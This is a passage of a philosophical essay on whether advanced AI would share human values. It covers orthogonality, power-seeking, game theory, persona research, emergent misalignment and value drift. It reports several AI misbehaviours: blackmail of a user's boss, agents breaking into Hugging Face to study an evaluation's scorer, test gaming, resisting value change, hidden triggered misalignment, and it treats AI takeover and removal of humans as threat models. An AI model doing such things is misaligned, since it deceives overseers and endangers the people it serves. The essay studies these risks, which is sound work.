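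Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues in effect that it could not. His argument relies on the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI research. An agent in a realistic world cannot examine every sequence of events that might be relevant to its decision, because there are too many. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

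According to Heylighen, living things cope by using values to determine what to ignore. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without working through the possible consequences. The taste is both a valuation that marks the berry as bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous. Evolution has produced many such shortcuts, which he calls "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection and reject a harmful action before it can kill the animal. No organism combines them into a single score. They often conflict, which he considers an advantage because fear can take over from hunger when the animal hears a twig crack.

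An agent that judged everything by one goal would lose these shortcuts. Heylighen imagines a paperclip maker trying to list every possible obstacle, including hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and every human being. It would then need a strategy against each one and more strategies for the side effects, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but adds the risk of rust. No computer could finish the task. He concludes that real-world intelligence cannot be separate from values. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis is false and the fear of a machine that sacrifices everything to one goal is unfounded.

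His own example of chess shows what is wrong with this. A player who looks six moves ahead and considers all 30 possible moves each time faces 729 million sequences, but considering only the three most promising moves reduces that to 729. Choosing those three takes a good sense of which moves are promising, but that sense can serve a single goal. Chess programs have beaten the best humans since the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned which moves to consider by playing against itself, with the result of the game as its only reward. An agent therefore needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on its goal.

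Heylighen can reasonably reply that chess is a closed world, and that rules of thumb from one kind of problem rarely carry over to another. No one has built a paperclip maximiser with the general competence of a human. But he has shown only that an agent cannot pursue a goal perfectly, and an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly can still harm people. A mining company, for example, can clear a village to dig a pit even though it cannot list every obstacle to its profits.

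Even if every intelligent agent needs many values that it cannot reduce to one, the argument does not specify which values. Darwin's bee-like people would have had many feelings to direct their attention, including the feeling that they ought to kill their brothers. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance. By his account, a mind that evolved elsewhere would have many values that suited its own ancestors, which is close to what premise 2 predicts.

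His argument is stronger for language models, which learn human values along with human knowledge from their training text. But people wrote that text, so these systems do not arrive at human values on their own. He may also expect too much from values learned this way. He claims there is zero probability that a language model would suggest human flesh as a raw material for paperclips, because the idea is so alien to common sense. Yet he also describes a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material with which to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends guardrails against such behaviour. Blackmail is a plausible next step in many human stories, so a model that chooses steps because they are plausible will choose some that are wrong.

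### Living with other agents

Sekatskaya thinks machines could come to share human values even if there are no objective moral truths. She draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits because they face similar problems, as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. In the same way, any intelligent beings that have to cooperate to survive might adopt similar norms. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since a species without such a rule would risk destroying itself.

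Bees complicate the example, because workers kill the drones in their own hive and the hive benefits. Convergent evolution also produces similarity only in the features that solve a shared problem. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water, but dolphins nurse their young and most sharks abandon theirs. Similarly, other minds could arrive at a norm against killing members of their own group without counting humans as members.

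Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to work out when cooperation benefits an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

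Repetition can change this. Suppose the agents play round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects for ever. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much an agent cares about the next round compared with this one. Steady cooperation is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

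3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent that values the next round at least half as much as this one does best to cooperate, even if it cares nothing for its partner. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Two agents who always defect are also in a stable position, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

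The calculation also assumes that the victim of a betrayal survives to retaliate. Suppose one agent can permanently remove the other, earning 5 points in that round and w points alone in each later round. The condition for cooperation becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − w). The threshold is still 0.5 when w is 1, but it rises to about 0.67 when w is 2 and 0.8 when w is 2.5. When w is 3, the threshold reaches 1, which no discount factor below 1 can meet, so an agent that could earn 3 or more points a round alone would do better to remove its partner however much it cared about the future.

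The totals below assume that the survivor earns 4 points a round.

| Discount factor | Cooperate for ever | Defect and face retaliation | Remove the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 401 |

For a patient agent, cooperation is more attractive than ordinary betrayal, but removing the other party is more attractive still. An advanced agent might be very patient. Self-interest gives such an agent a reason to get along with its equals, but it gives the agent a reason to get along with humans only to the extent that it needs them. Humans have treated many animals in much this way. Chickens, for example, have not benefited from the norms that humans developed for dealing with one another.

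#### Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill

Sekatskaya acknowledges that an AI system that had acquired something like a human moral sense might delete it and take over, if it could rewrite itself. She responds with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and might even make them enjoy killing them. Nearly everyone would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward, risked no punishment, and knew that they cared about babies only because of how humans evolved. She argues that a machine that truly identified with its moral sense would refuse the digital equivalent for the same reason.

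The thought experiment is persuasive about why agents would keep their values, but it is irrelevant to how they acquire them. People refuse the pill because they judge it by the values they already have. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it love babies for the same reason, which is why Dung argues it would not reform. If Sekatskaya is right, machines would tend to keep the values they started with, whether or not those were human values.

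She also doubts that a machine would identify with human values if humans did not apply those values to it. A system that learns to value autonomy and freedom from coercion will notice whether it has them. She therefore proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give AI systems legal rights, including the right not to be deleted and the right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they run on.

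Sekatskaya gives several self-interested reasons for machines to keep to the contract even if they never really adopt human values. There would be many machines, so if any tried to seize control, the others could unite with humans against them. Human civilisation would supply energy and microchips, and simulating it would take a lot of resources and be unreliable. A war would put all of this at risk. In terms of the game, she argues that w is lower than it looks and that an attack might fail. Either can change whether an attack is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose success is worth 41 points, as in the table, and failure leaves the attacker with the 5 points from the round of the attack and nothing afterwards. An attack then beats the 30 points from cooperation only if its chance of success is above about 69 per cent.

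These reasons could all weaken with time. Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work. Once it did, it would no longer need human suppliers. The protection other AI systems provide would last longer, but only if they saw an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. An agent that keeps the peace because war is too risky shares a value with humans only in the sense that two hostile armies do when both prefer a ceasefire.

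### Shared means

Bostrom's 2012 paper also popularized the idea of instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro had proposed in 2008. Some things help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence, and keeping one's present goals. A machine can achieve more if it stays switched on, whether its goal is to make paperclips or to cure diseases.

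Believers in the orthogonality thesis generally expect minds to converge only on instrumental goals, such as defending themselves, saving for the future and finding things out. These shared goals would make other minds look familiar, but the resemblance would not help humans. Minds that value the same resources might fight over them, as two countries that depend on the same river might fight over its water.

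In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how far the idea is true. He defines power as the range of results an agent could bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, he assigns them at random, favouring no outcome over another. He then proves that if one option lets the agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. The best result under the narrower option is also available under the wider one, and for some goals an additional result is better still. If the wider option extends the agent's choices in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it. Survival is usually the wider option, since a destroyed agent has no choices left, while a surviving one could normally do nothing and get the same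 result as if it had been destroyed.

Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because each opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, because B leaves a one in six chance of the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a half chance of success rather than a third. Neither option gives both agents more power to get what they want.

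The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents to find this tempting unless they are already well placed or the downsides are severe. In a world of many competing powers, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza are all so accommodating that any one of them could decide the toppings, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict starts when agents want different things and will not give way.

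Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that artificial agents would lack such concerns or have too little of them.

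Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows that, under most ways of assigning rewards to situations, the best policy for an agent tends to keep its options open. An agent that has been switched off has no options, so most assignments of rewards favour staying on. Thorstad imagines developers replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour entering it, so developers could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, then the number of options is a poor guide to how such an agent will behave.

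Thorstad's deeper complaint, which also applies to Yudkowsky's space of minds, is that the number of possible minds with bad values does not show how likely such minds are to arise. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but swapping the values he gives these two outcomes would describe a possible person who would rather rob her. If the list also included blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That does not mean he came close to becoming one, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning could still reliably conclude that it would be better to switch itself off than to disempower humanity.

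This last step depends on the point that divides Railton from Dung, which is whether learning what is right tends to make a machine care about it. A capacity for moral learning would make a machine safe if learning has this effect, but not if the machine can learn ethics without caring, as it might learn the rules of a foreign sport. Thorstad has shown that counting possible goals cannot settle the matter in the fatalist's favour, but not that machines would come to share human values. Even if he is right that most artificial agents would not want to rule anyone, they might still want nothing that humans would recognise as worthwhile; a harmless agent might, for example, spend a billion years counting sheep.

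Nick Land, the philosopher whom Patel had in mind as a possible fatalist, used the same shared drives to attack the orthogonality thesis. In his blog post *Against Orthogonality* (2013), he argued that these drives are the only real purposes, because every final value in nature began as an instrumental one that outgrew its original use. He thought the drive towards greater intelligence included all the others, so an advanced mind would not keep pursuing a goal as trivial as making paperclips. Land therefore expected minds to converge on the growth of intelligence itself, a goal that leaves as little room for human attachments as making paperclips does.

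His account of where final values come from does not support this prediction. If human values began as means to survival and reproduction, they now vary widely, and people often put them ahead of the ends they once served. A mother who runs back into a burning house is trying to save her child, not to become more intelligent, gather resources or stay alive.

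## What values AI systems trained on human text have

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they do not have to work out human values by reasoning alone. If developers build the first advanced agents in a similar way, premises 1 and 2 of the fatalist objection could both be true and still be a poor guide to the values those agents start with.

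Heylighen expects training on human writing to transmit human values along with human knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training selects for useful behaviour and leaves AI systems with strange drives underlying that behaviour.

### How training could produce either result

A model is first trained through pretraining, in which it reads part of a document and predicts what comes next. The training process adjusts the model's parameters based on its errors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this would teach a model about people. In one of the paper's examples, a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants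 and how that conflicts with helping Linda.

After pretraining, a model can simulate many such characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Developers then reward helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourage harmful ones. According to the persona selection model, this later stage mostly refines one character, the Assistant, using what the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account by the company that makes Claude, claims that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. But human-like values are not necessarily good, since human writing also depicts many liars and murderers.

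Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same training process to produce much stranger values. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well, rather than writing values into it, and many different drives could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar instead of a desire for energy or descendants. The difference hardly mattered until chemists invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and people bought it. Similarly, a model that learned to please its users might care about something that merely occurred alongside their satisfaction during training. With enough power, it could obtain that thing without the users.

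Reinforcement learning makes this easier to imagine. Suppose a model is trained to repair programs and scored by an automatic test. A model that cares about working software and a model that cares only about the test can both get full marks, so training on the score doesn't favour the first. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

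The two predictions differ over what produces the Assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme pictures. In one, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. In the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. An actor can play a drunk while sober, so a convincing human character does not prove that human motives produced it. But pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so it is hard to see why it would create a hidden actor with its own plans. The case for alien drives is therefore stronger for later training, when developers reward a model for getting results.

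### Where current models stand among human values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. They placed both on ten scales from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they queried each model 150,000 times across 625 scenarios and studied the spread of its answers.

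The models were not much like average people. The human baseline for distance from the global human mean was 0.527. Leading models classed as closed-source averaged 0.984, and open-source ones 0.752. Individual models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. The leading closed-source models most often resembled the "Dynamic Challenger" group, which scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction and made up only 10.5 per cent of the human sample. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training text and human feedback both favour values that people like to endorse, which pushes models past the human average towards an idealised extreme.

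This is evidence that models have an unusual mixture of human values, but the method could not have detected a value that no human has ever had. It converts every answer into a position on ten human scales, so a model with such a value would still be scored only on those scales. The finding that many models vary less than any national population is also weaker than it looks, because one person who answered the same survey many times would probably vary less than a country too.

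The effects of training models to follow instructions matter more for the fatalist objection. This training shifted the values of every model family the researchers examined, but in different directions. Alibaba's Qwen models moved almost directly towards the human average, while early versions of Meta's Llama moved in a quite different direction. Developers' choices therefore affect which values a model expresses, but making a model's answers more consistent does not necessarily make them more human.

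Surveys show how models answer researchers' questions, which differ from what ordinary users ask for. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, across three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers looked for values that tended to occur together. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution, rigour and depth. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the users' expressed values. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, could come away with different ideas of how good it is.

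These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four main patterns accounted for only 15 per cent of that variation. But Anthropic did not deliberately choose these differences and does not yet know what caused them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which compares 12 leading models with physicians on clinical decisions, also treats a value profile as specific to one version of a model. A developer that has measured one model's values cannot assume that the next model will share them.

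The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Claude. The study began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. It found 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The most frequent were those of a conscientious employee, led by helpfulness (23.4 per cent of these conversations) and professionalism (22.9 per cent), followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. The values users stated were more varied, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 per cent of conversations.

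Claude strongly resisted its users' values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when a user wanted harmful material and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". In these cases it tended to state its ethical principles openly, whereas it usually left its values implicit when helping. Claude very rarely expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and the researchers thought that some of these cases might come from users who had got around its safeguards.

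Huang and colleagues count anything that appears to guide a reply as a value, and they accept that conversations alone cannot fully reveal a system's underlying values. A shop assistant who is patient with customers all day may be a patient person or may want to keep the job. Similarly, the conversations show that Claude usually acts as if it had the values its developer intended, but not whether it has those values or acts that way for another reason.

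### Whether a model has values of its own

If a model's choices depended mostly on the wording of the question, it would have no standing preferences, and so no values, human or alien. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions.

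The researchers then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks the outcomes and explains the choices. They allowed for some randomness by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If a model's preferences ran in circles, no set of numbers would fit them well.

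Utilities fitted the models' preferences better as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learn from overlapping data. If so, the models did not discover the same values independently, and their similarity is not evidence against premise 2.

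Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model might deny favouring any country if asked outright, which would contradict its pattern of choices. But both the denial and the choices would be answers to hypothetical questions, and neither shows what the model would do with real lives at stake. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, but more opposed to gaining power by force.

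Critics doubt that such methods measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind using surveys to compare models with human cultures, including the assumption that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the test. They found that presenting a question differently could change a model's apparent preference, and that its views on some issues were a poor guide to its views on others. They were criticising cultural surveys, not *Utility Engineering*, which averaged over the two orders of the options. But that averaging does not show that a preference would stay the same if the choice were described differently.

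*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the claims of Mazeika and colleagues more directly. The test relied on the idea that someone who prefers a seaside holiday to a new bicycle should still prefer the holiday if the weather forecast improves. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

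Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. The models could identify the better of two versions 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. Yet a model might choose version four over an unrelated outcome more often than it chose version five, which was better. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 per cent. Reasoning raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

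The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as failure, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. It may also be too lenient, because a model that gives the same answer whatever happens to the outcome never becomes less likely to choose it, and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 per cent, but its average choices barely changed as the outcomes improved, so part of its score may reflect answers that don't respond to the outcomes rather than coherence.

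Coherence also varied by subject. Models with reasoning switched on averaged 89 per cent on questions about life and species but 39 per cent on questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, where people argue more about freedom than about the value of life. If so, some of the incoherence comes from humans. Current models seem to have preferences stable enough to predict many of their choices, but no single ranking that governs all of them.

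### How narrow training can change a model's values

Values that come from human text might still be easy to dislodge. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, including some recommendations that AI enslave humans. This broad change did not occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

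Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would write such replies. Someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is probably careless or malicious, so training on the examples makes the Assistant more like such a person. Writing the same code for a security class doesn't suggest either trait, because the writer is only doing what the teacher asked.

Two later studies support part of this explanation, since they suggest that narrow training strengthens something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity, linked to personas, that existed before the narrow training. Ordinary narrow training made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when the researchers removed the pattern from the model's activity throughout that training.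 Adding the pattern to a model that had received no narrow training made that model broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict which of its answers would be misaligned afterwards.

Why training makes some models misaligned is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival explanations, some emphasising the intent implied by the data and others emphasising properties of the training process. It also notes that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that the usual score may not distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. Some attempted fixes only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

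Researchers also dispute how easily the effect occurs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty cut this to 20–25 per cent, depending on the method. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so in most cases developers could avoid the problem by stopping training early and still keep over 90 per cent of the improvement on the task. However, larger models tended to show more severe misalignment.

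Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that nobody who trained a model on insecure code was trying to make it want to rule humanity, so training clearly produced something the developers didn't intend. But the result was also a familiar human type, a villain who is bad in many ways at once. Insecure code, harmful advice and contempt for people go together in human stories, but there would be no particular reason for them to go together if alien drives had taken over. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that models absorb human ideas about character than that they have good character. It also suggests that a model's values can change faster than its knowledge.

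### Behaviour that nobody planned

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a strange result in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. When researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task, the copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Many conversations then moved on to profuse thanks, spiritual themes, Sanskrit words and emoji, and some ended in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

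Few human conversations end like this, but every ingredient comes from human writing, and a modest tendency could account for the ending without an alien drive. If each copy tends to agree warmly and go slightly deeper than the last message, the effect grows with every exchange, much as a microphone beside its own loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. This explanation is a conjecture. Whether or not it is correct, a system can learn human habits and combine them into behaviour that no human author intended, a result that falls between the two predictions.

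Other odd behaviour has a more obvious human source. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it seemed to play worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to reward either behaviour, but a person in the same position might well act that way.

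Even a goal that seems alien can come from human writing. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training had given Claude a desire to make paperclips. Paperclips are the standard example in human writing about dangerous AI, which made them a natural completion. Whether a model confesses to a secret goal or denies having one, its statement is therefore poor evidence of what it is trying to do.

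### From present models to extremely powerful ones

The prediction that AI systems will have alien drives is mainly about what they will do once they have options they lack now. Someone who watched early humans eat fruit could not have known whether they wanted energy or sweetness, because fruit provided both. Similarly, a model that cares about users and one that cares about some sign of satisfied users may behave alike until the second can produce the sign more easily without users. Good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when it has that option.

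Future systems may also be trained differently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers come to use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and the extra training distorts the persona that the model learned from human text. Results from systems shaped mostly by human writing might not apply to systems trained this way. A system capable enough to recognise a test could also give whatever answers its developers wanted.

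This evidence is weak, but it still counts. If developers continue to start from human text, advanced agents will begin with detailed knowledge of human values and with characters formed from human writing, so their likely starting point is very different from a random choice among all possible minds. If Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed every sign of human-like motivation as a mask, no behaviour of present systems could count against their prediction, and so none could support it.

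Philosophers disagree about whether extremely powerful AI systems would have goals that conflict with human ones. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that hopes for alignment face significant challenges. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that their arguments do not show that such systems would destroy humanity.

Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that models rewarded for responses people approve of will have suitable goals in new situations. They cite research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model receives correct feedback and still learns the wrong goal. In one case, a model learned to ask the user at least one question before calculating an answer, even when it already had all the information it needed. Svarc accepts that simple failures can illustrate more serious ones, but thinks there is a large gap between asking a redundant question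 and destroying humanity. He adds that researchers designed many of the examples to produce failures, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. His objections weaken the case for pessimism, but they do not show that the training method works for systems that people can no longer supervise closely.

Cappelen and his co-authors also argue from instrumental convergence that advanced systems would seek power. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that such systems need not sacrifice everything else for it. An advanced system might have many goals, including deference to people or respect for fair procedures, though Svarc does not claim to know that this is likely.

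Their remaining argument about goals is that people will want AI workers that pursue long-term plans on behalf of some people rather than others, so companies and governments will build them, and these systems will come into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states also invest for the long term, favour their own citizens and fight other countries, yet this alone does not show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states have destroyed weaker peoples, and an advanced AI system might not depend on humans the way a state depends on its citizens and soldiers.

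The conflict in this last argument could arise even if AI systems had human values. An AI system that negotiates ruthlessly for one company against another has adopted the goals of the people who own it. If such systems fought, they would fight over human aims, as armies do now.

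## Whether values would last over long times and across space

An AI system that started with human values might not keep them, and humanity's descendants might not either. Premise 3 of the fatalist objection is that values change over long periods and across space, and that nothing keeps them fixed. Such change is value drift if earlier members of the population would not endorse it. The abolition of slavery, for example, was drift only if slave-owning societies would still have rejected it after thinking it through.

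### Cultural change without AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2023 that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. He assumed that human cultures are very plastic, so people who grow up in different societies can want very different things. He also assumed that cultures have changed over the past 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Hanson concluded that humanity's descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds advanced AI, and may come into conflict with people alive today.

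A thousand years of cultural change would take 20 years at fifty times the present rate. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several debates in which Hanson defended his view. Hanson said that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas a few centuries ago doubling took about 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took about 250,000. Another fiftyfold acceleration would cut the doubling time to less than four months.

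Growth that fast could not last long. An economy that doubled every 0.3 years would double 333 times in a century and end up about 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If cultural change tracks economic change, it should slow down when growth does. Hanson's assumptions therefore support a burst of rapid change better than unending change, though the burst alone could still change values a great deal.

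Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who debated Hanson, thinks human biology limits how far human values can change. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because there is something consistent about how humans have adapted to their circumstances. He thought an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and see much good in it. Hanson said the visitor might hate that people no longer worship the visitor's gods or respect their family lineages, that they talk back to authority, and that they care more about romance than about devotion to family. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient religion was a practical bargain, and that someone who worshipped Apollo for the benefits would stop on learning there were none. Hanson doubted that most people hold their attitudes to marriage, war or death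 for such practical reasons.

Hanson's own account of history gives Mowshowitz some support. Hanson thinks farming replaced forager values with hierarchy and obedience, and that growing wealth has since let people partly return to forager values such as democracy, travel and promiscuity, at least outside work. This return would be surprising if culture could shape people without limit, since their ancestors had given up these habits thousands of years earlier. One explanation is that farming suppressed inherited tendencies without removing them.

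However, biology can limit drift only while people keep it. Descendants who could edit their genes, or who lived as digital copies of human brains, could change the inherited tendencies too. AI systems have no such biology. As Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson expects a different limit to apply to them, because he thinks developers will design AI systems to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into social roles that humans have shaped. That limit would weaken once AI systems worked mainly for one another.

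Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also debated Hanson, was more concerned with the rate of change. He said people might accept a change of 1 per cent in each generation, even if it eventually led to a very different future, but an abrupt takeover would give them much less chance to influence what replaced them. If every generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, about 37 per cent of the original values would remain after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500. Gradual change can therefore take values just as far from where they started, but it gives each generation time to notice a change and resist it. Hanson replied that people were comparing AI systems of the far future with humans of today, although early AI systems will be a lot like people and distant human descendants may not be. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that he also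 suspects prejudice against metal minds.

Mowshowitz described Hanson as thinking that alignment is easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, and Hanson agreed. This is close to the stronger reading of premise 3, that nothing could ever keep values from changing. Hanson thinks that controlling long-term change would require some form of global government, and that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished. But he expects some human legacies to survive. The locations of cities and the choice of computer languages have persisted because so much else came to depend on them, and he thinks a choice such as democracy over autocracy could last in a similar way.

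### Selection at an expanding frontier

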